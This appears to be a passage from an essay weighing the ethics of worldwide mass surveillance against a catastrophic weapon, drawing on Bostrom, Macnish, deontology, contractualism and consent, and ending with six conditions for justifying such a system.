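*T* may be larger than *D* because people can recover from devastation as Bostrom defines it. If 15 percent of humanity died, about 6.8 billion people would remain, roughly the world's population in the late 2000s. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people. Recovery would be harder if the survivors could still make the weapon, but they would be free to try different ways of living with it, which a permanent tyranny might never allow.

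Bostrom also mentions a stricter version of his hypothesis, in which the default outcome is extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. If the weapon would kill everyone, the devastation would be at least as permanent as the tyranny, and *T* could easily be smaller than *D*.

The panopticon might even make tyranny less likely, which would make *t* negative. Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm could prevent a worse one built in panic. If the risk of tyranny were 16 percent with waiting and 5 percent with careful building, *t* would be minus 11 points. With *T* at 5, that reduction would be worth as much as preventing 0.55 of a devastation, so the panopticon would be worth building even if it never caught an attacker.

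That result makes the reply interesting, but it should also make us suspicious of it. The reply depends entirely on a guess about what frightened governments would otherwise do, and someone who wanted mass surveillance for other reasons could always guess that those governments would do something terrible.

### What the formula leaves out

The terms depend on each other. Sensors in bedrooms and lawyers' offices would help catch attackers, but they would also help a ruler find his opponents. If such sensors raised the share of danger removed from 50 to 60 percent, they would prevent another 0.01 of a devastation, in expectation, against the unlikely threat. If *T* is 5, an increase of only 0.2 percentage points in the risk of tyranny would cancel that gain.

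Nobody knows most of these values even roughly. Suppose someone thinks the added risk of tyranny is equally likely to be 1 percent or 25 percent. The average is 13 percent, which is within the 16-point limit for the likely threat when *T* is 5. If the higher guess were 35 percent, the average would be 18 percent and surveillance would be the worse choice. The answer therefore depends mostly on the pessimistic guess, for which there is the least evidence. Some people deal with such uncertainty by choosing whatever works tolerably under every plausible assumption. This favours vaccines and clean air, which are useful even if the weapon never appears.

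The formula only adds up the losses, but it also matters who bears them. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, virologists, chemists and people whose religion or politics the authorities distrust would probably face far more than their share of the false alarms. A tyranny might persecute a minority terribly while leaving most people fairly comfortable.

The formula counts only one threat, and counting more would strengthen the case for surveillance. Bostrom wants protection against many possible inventions, and thinks technology could safely keep developing under both strong policing and strong global governance. If a panopticon also halved the danger from two more threats, each as likely as the first, it would prevent an expected 0.15 devastations instead of 0.05, and the limit on *t* would rise from 3 points to 13 when *T* is 1. But it would have to keep running while those threats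 appeared, which would give its rulers more time to abuse it. Some narrower measures, such as air disinfection, would also protect against several threats.

### Rights and catastrophe

Someone who judges policies only by their expected results can apply the formula as it stands. Many people instead hold deontological views, which say that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes two plausible ways for deontologists to deal with a catastrophe.

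Absolutists hold that some moral duties apply whatever the consequences. Immanuel Kant endorsed the Latin saying that one should do justice though the world perish. If everyone has an absolute right not to be watched without grounds for suspicion, mass surveillance is wrong however likely the devastation is and however well the cameras work.

Threshold deontologists think a duty holds until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. They might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand. On the formula's assumptions, a panopticon would save an average of about 970 million lives from the likely threat and 60 million from the unlikely one. Both numbers far exceed a thousand, and being watched is much less bad than being tortured.

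But it isn't clear that a threshold view should use averages. Against the unlikely threat, there is a 95 percent chance that the panopticon would make no difference to whether devastation occurs, in which case billions of people would have lost a right for nothing. A threshold deontologist could reasonably require the disaster to be probable as well as enormous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deontologists have only recently begun to ask how duties apply when the outcome is uncertain.

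Critics also ask why a threshold should be at 1,000 lives rather than 900. The philosopher Larry Alexander pointed out that any exact number has an odd result. If the people in danger are one short of the threshold, it might be permissible to endanger one more and then kill an innocent person to save them all. Similarly, a government could neglect vaccines and so make the expected disaster large enough to justify mass surveillance. This is a good reason to measure the danger only after governments have done everything else they reasonably can.

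On another version of the view, a worse wrong needs a worse disaster to justify it. This can have much the same effect as giving extra weight to the harm we ourselves cause. If we counted every harm from the panopticon twice, the limit for the likely threat would fall from 79 points to 38.5 when *T* is 1, and the limit for the unlikely threat would fall from 3 points to 0.5.

A concern for individuals can also make surveillance easier to justify. Some philosophers think that no number of small burdens, such as headaches, can outweigh a death. If the ordinary burden of being watched is that small, *C* drops out of the comparison, and the limit for the unlikely threat rises from 3 points to 5.

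Other deontologists think the central wrong is using people's bodies, labour or talents to benefit others without their consent. One test is whether the benefit would have come about without the person. If an innocent woman had never existed, the police would still have caught the attacker across the street, unless it was her tag that filmed him. By this test, the police don't use her by watching her, but they do if they make her carry a camera that watches her neighbours. This would count against compulsory tags but not against fixed cameras. It would also give surprisingly little protection to innocent people whom the police detained by mistake, because detaining them does not help stop the attack.

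### Is watching people wrong in itself?

Persson and Savulescu deny that there is a moral right to privacy. In *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*, they argue that acquiring information is something that happens in us, as when we overhear a conversation, rather than an action. On their view, we can have rights against what people do to get information or what they do with it, but not against their having it. They add in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement* that there might still be legal rights to privacy.

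If they are right, a panopticon's operators would violate nobody's rights merely by knowing what everyone is doing. But the strongest objections to a panopticon concern how the operators get that knowledge, such as by strapping a camera to someone's neck, and how they use it, such as by arresting a dissident. The argument doesn't answer those objections. It might reduce *C*, but it doesn't affect the risk of tyranny.

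In *Just Surveillance*, Macnish (2014) judges surveillance by principles that philosophers developed for war. Starting surveillance requires a just cause, the right intention, a proper authority, a lack of better options, a public declaration, a reasonable chance of success and a benefit in proportion to the harm. The methods must also be proportionate and must distinguish legitimate targets from other people. In *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, Bellaby uses a similar list to limit the harm done by intelligence work and to say when that harm is justified.

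A panopticon could perhaps satisfy most of these principles if the threat were specific and terrible enough, but it would fail the last one because it watches everyone. Macnish thinks someone against whom there is no evidence has done nothing to become a target, just as a civilian in war has done nothing to lose the right not to be attacked. Watching such a person clearly breaches the principle, "regardless of the result".

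This would also rule out much ordinary surveillance if applied strictly. A car park camera films hundreds of people nobody suspects, yet Macnish treats cameras where car theft is common as more proportionate than tapping a whole city's phones. He also says surveillance should discriminate "as much as possible", which leaves some room for a system whose software discards nearly everything before a person sees it.

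Even just war theory has an exception for catastrophe. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that a "supreme emergency" could justify attacking civilians. He thinks this exception might have covered Britain's bombing of German cities while a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other effective weapon. But most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that danger had passed. His example supports an exception for extreme danger, but it also supports the fear that governments will keep using the exception for too long.

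### Irreversible losses and future generations

A person who cared only about permanent losses would choose the panopticon if it lowered the chance of permanent ruin by more than it raised the chance of permanent tyranny. If survivors were certain to recover from the devastation, that person would reject any panopticon that added even a small risk of permanent tyranny. But recovery isn't certain. If there were a 10 percent chance that civilization never recovered, the panopticon would lower the chance of permanent ruin by 8.1 percentage points against the likely threat and by 0.5 points against the unlikely one.

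The wish to avoid irreversible mistakes is often a reason to wait, since a government can build a mass surveillance system later but may be unable to get rid of one. But waiting keeps both options open only if there is enough time to build the system once the danger is clear. If the technology could arrive within weeks of the warning, waiting might be as irreversible as building.

Caring about future generations can support either side. Suppose only people alive today mattered, and they had 40 years left on average. A permanent tyranny that halved the value of their lives would be about 3.3 times as bad as the devastation, and the limit on *t* would be about 24 points for the likely threat. If people living over the next thousand years mattered equally, and the survivors of the devastation would soon recover, the limit would be about 1 point.

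If the weapon would cause extinction, concern for future people favors surveillance instead, because extinction would destroy about twice as much of the future as the tyranny would. The running cost of surveillance would be tiny by comparison. Surveillance would then be the better choice against the likely threat however much it raised the risk of tyranny, and against the unlikely threat as long as it raised that risk by less than 10 percentage points. So whether concern for the future favors surveillance depends on which disaster would destroy more of that future.

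### Who may decide?

No existing institution has clear authority to put everybody on earth under surveillance. The nearest precedent is probably UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which in 2004 required every state to adopt laws against terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The Council could give global surveillance some legal basis, but it has only 15 members, so most countries would have no vote. Any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and those five would be the most likely to want exemptions for their own laboratories. Bostrom also acknowledges that people might see a world government as less legitimate than their own because it is further removed from them.

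Macnish thinks a legitimate state usually has a strong claim to conduct domestic surveillance for public safety. He says the mere fear of corruption or totalitarianism should not override the need to protect people, but he also wants to consider how likely and extensive the corruption would be. For a worldwide panopticon, the concern about corruption or totalitarianism rests on more than mere fear.

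Almost everybody wants governments to prevent mass murder, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to wear a camera. Even if 90 percent of people voted for a panopticon, 800 million would live under it against their will, along with children and everyone born later. But consent can't be the whole basis of the decision, because a pathogen would also kill people who never agreed to the risk of going without surveillance.

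Contractualists ask what people would accept, or could not reasonably reject, under fair conditions, rather than whether everyone actually consents. One such condition is choosing without knowing who you will be. If a disaster would kill 15 percent of humanity, a panopticon would reduce your chance of dying in it from 13.5 percent to 1.35 percent for the likely threat, and from 1.5 percent to 0.75 percent for the unlikely one. You might accept a serious risk of persecution in exchange for the first reduction but not the second. Philosophers disagree about how cautious people would be in this position. John Rawls thought they would protect basic liberties first, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever produced the most well-being.

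A real vote would probably take place when people were frightened. Bostrom expects that a High-tech Panopticon would have wide support after a few major cities had been destroyed. Days after the September 2001 attacks, 55 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that ordinary people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later, 40 percent said so.

Consent given out of fear can still be valid. A patient may agree to an operation because she is terrified of dying, and her consent counts if the disease is real, the surgeon has told her about the alternatives, and she can refuse. Handing your wallet to a robber doesn't count as consent, because the robber created the danger. Consent to a panopticon would be like the patient's only if the government described the threat honestly and had not made it worse by neglecting other defences. If the details of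 the weapon had to stay secret, voters would need to rely on experts who did not answer to the government.

The comparison with the patient is also limited because she can change her mind, whereas nobody can leave a worldwide panopticon. The best substitute for being able to leave would be to decide, before any emergency, what evidence would justify starting and ending the surveillance, and then to vote regularly on whether to continue it. Those votes would be meaningful only if the government could not use the panopticon to influence them.

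### Six conditions

Each part of the comparison suggests something that people could check before building a panopticon.

1. **There is a specific Type-1 threat.** A general suspicion that some black ball exists would not be enough. Scientists in several countries, including some with no stake in the surveillance system, would have to confirm in confidence that the weapon would work and estimate how many people could use it. They would also have to judge whether survivors could recover.

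2. **No narrower measure is adequate.** Governments would have to pay for the best alternatives and test them, for example by trying to buy the ingredients secretly or by measuring infections in buildings with disinfected air. They need not wait for every alternative to fail in practice. As Macnish says of war, a state that waits for enemy soldiers to arrive may have waited too long. But there should be good evidence that the remaining danger is large.

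3. **Interception is close to perfect.** If one release could kill billions and 8,000 people would try, the system could miss no more than about one attacker in 11,500 to have an even chance of stopping them all. To show this with 95 percent confidence, it would have to stop about 34,500 realistic mock attacks in a row. A bomb that destroys one city at a time would require much less. Stopping 97 percent of attackers might be enough to prevent devastation, and about 100 successes in a row would show that.

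4. **The system can cover the world without a war.** Every state where someone could make the weapon would have to join, including the nuclear powers, and let inspectors into its military laboratories. Signatures alone would not show this. Inspectors would have to test coverage inside each country. If the weapon could only do local damage, a few countries could stay out.

5. **The constraints hold against the people in charge.** It would be good evidence if independent key-holders had refused an improper order from a powerful leader and kept their positions, or if an opposition party had won an election and taken control while the system was running. Statistics would be hard to obtain. If 30 democracies each ran a national system for ten years and nobody captured any of them, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk was below about 1 percent. A yearly risk of 1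 percent adds up to 18 percent over 20 years, which is already above the 16-point limit for the likely threat when *T* is 5.

6. **There is a real end date.** The tags should stop working unless several independent bodies renew them, and engineers should be making measurable progress on a defence that would make surveillance unnecessary. If no defence seems possible, the system has to be judged as permanent. Duration matters even without abuse. If being watched made life 5 percent less valuable, the burden would exceed the whole benefit against the unlikely threat after six years. Against the likely threat, 20 years would lower the limit on *t* from 16 points to about 13 when *T* is 5.

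For someone who relies on expected value, meeting one condition easily can make up for falling short on another. Suppose the threat were likely, *T* were 5 and the panopticon raised the risk of tyranny by only 1 point. The panopticon would then be worth having if it removed just 8 percent of the danger. But against 8,000 people with a pathogen, removing even 8 percent would require it to miss no more than about one attacker in 3,100, so the third condition can be relaxed only slightly.

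Some of the conditions also conflict. The more secret the weapon's details have to be, the harder it is for citizens to check that the threat is real or that the software looks only for it. If a system is powerful enough to cover every country, no country may be able to restrain it. A short warning may make narrower measures inadequate, but leaves no time for 34,500 mock attacks or ten years of trials.

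### Who would accept these conditions?

People who judge by expected value could accept the list as a practical guide, though they would ignore a condition whenever surveillance had the higher expected value without it. Threshold deontologists could also accept the list, and many would insist that the disaster be likely. People in Pettit's republican tradition would care most about the fifth condition, because they object to unchecked power.

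Tabarrok could accept the list and still claim that a panopticon would *probably* do more harm than good, as long as he predicted that governments would hardly ever meet the conditions on constraints and end dates.

Bostrom might find the list too strict. He worries about inventions that nobody sees coming, and a government that waited for a specific threat might have only days to respond. But a general defence against future inventions has no natural end date, since people will keep inventing things. Someone who shares his worry has to justify permanent mass surveillance against a threat of unknown size, and under the formula the acceptable risk of tyranny is much lower for such a threat than for a known and likely one.

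Absolutists would reject mass surveillance even if a government met all six conditions, and so would anyone who applied Macnish's principle of discrimination without exceptions. They can admit that billions of people might die as a result, but they think the attackers would be responsible for those deaths and that a state may not treat everyone as a suspect to prevent them.
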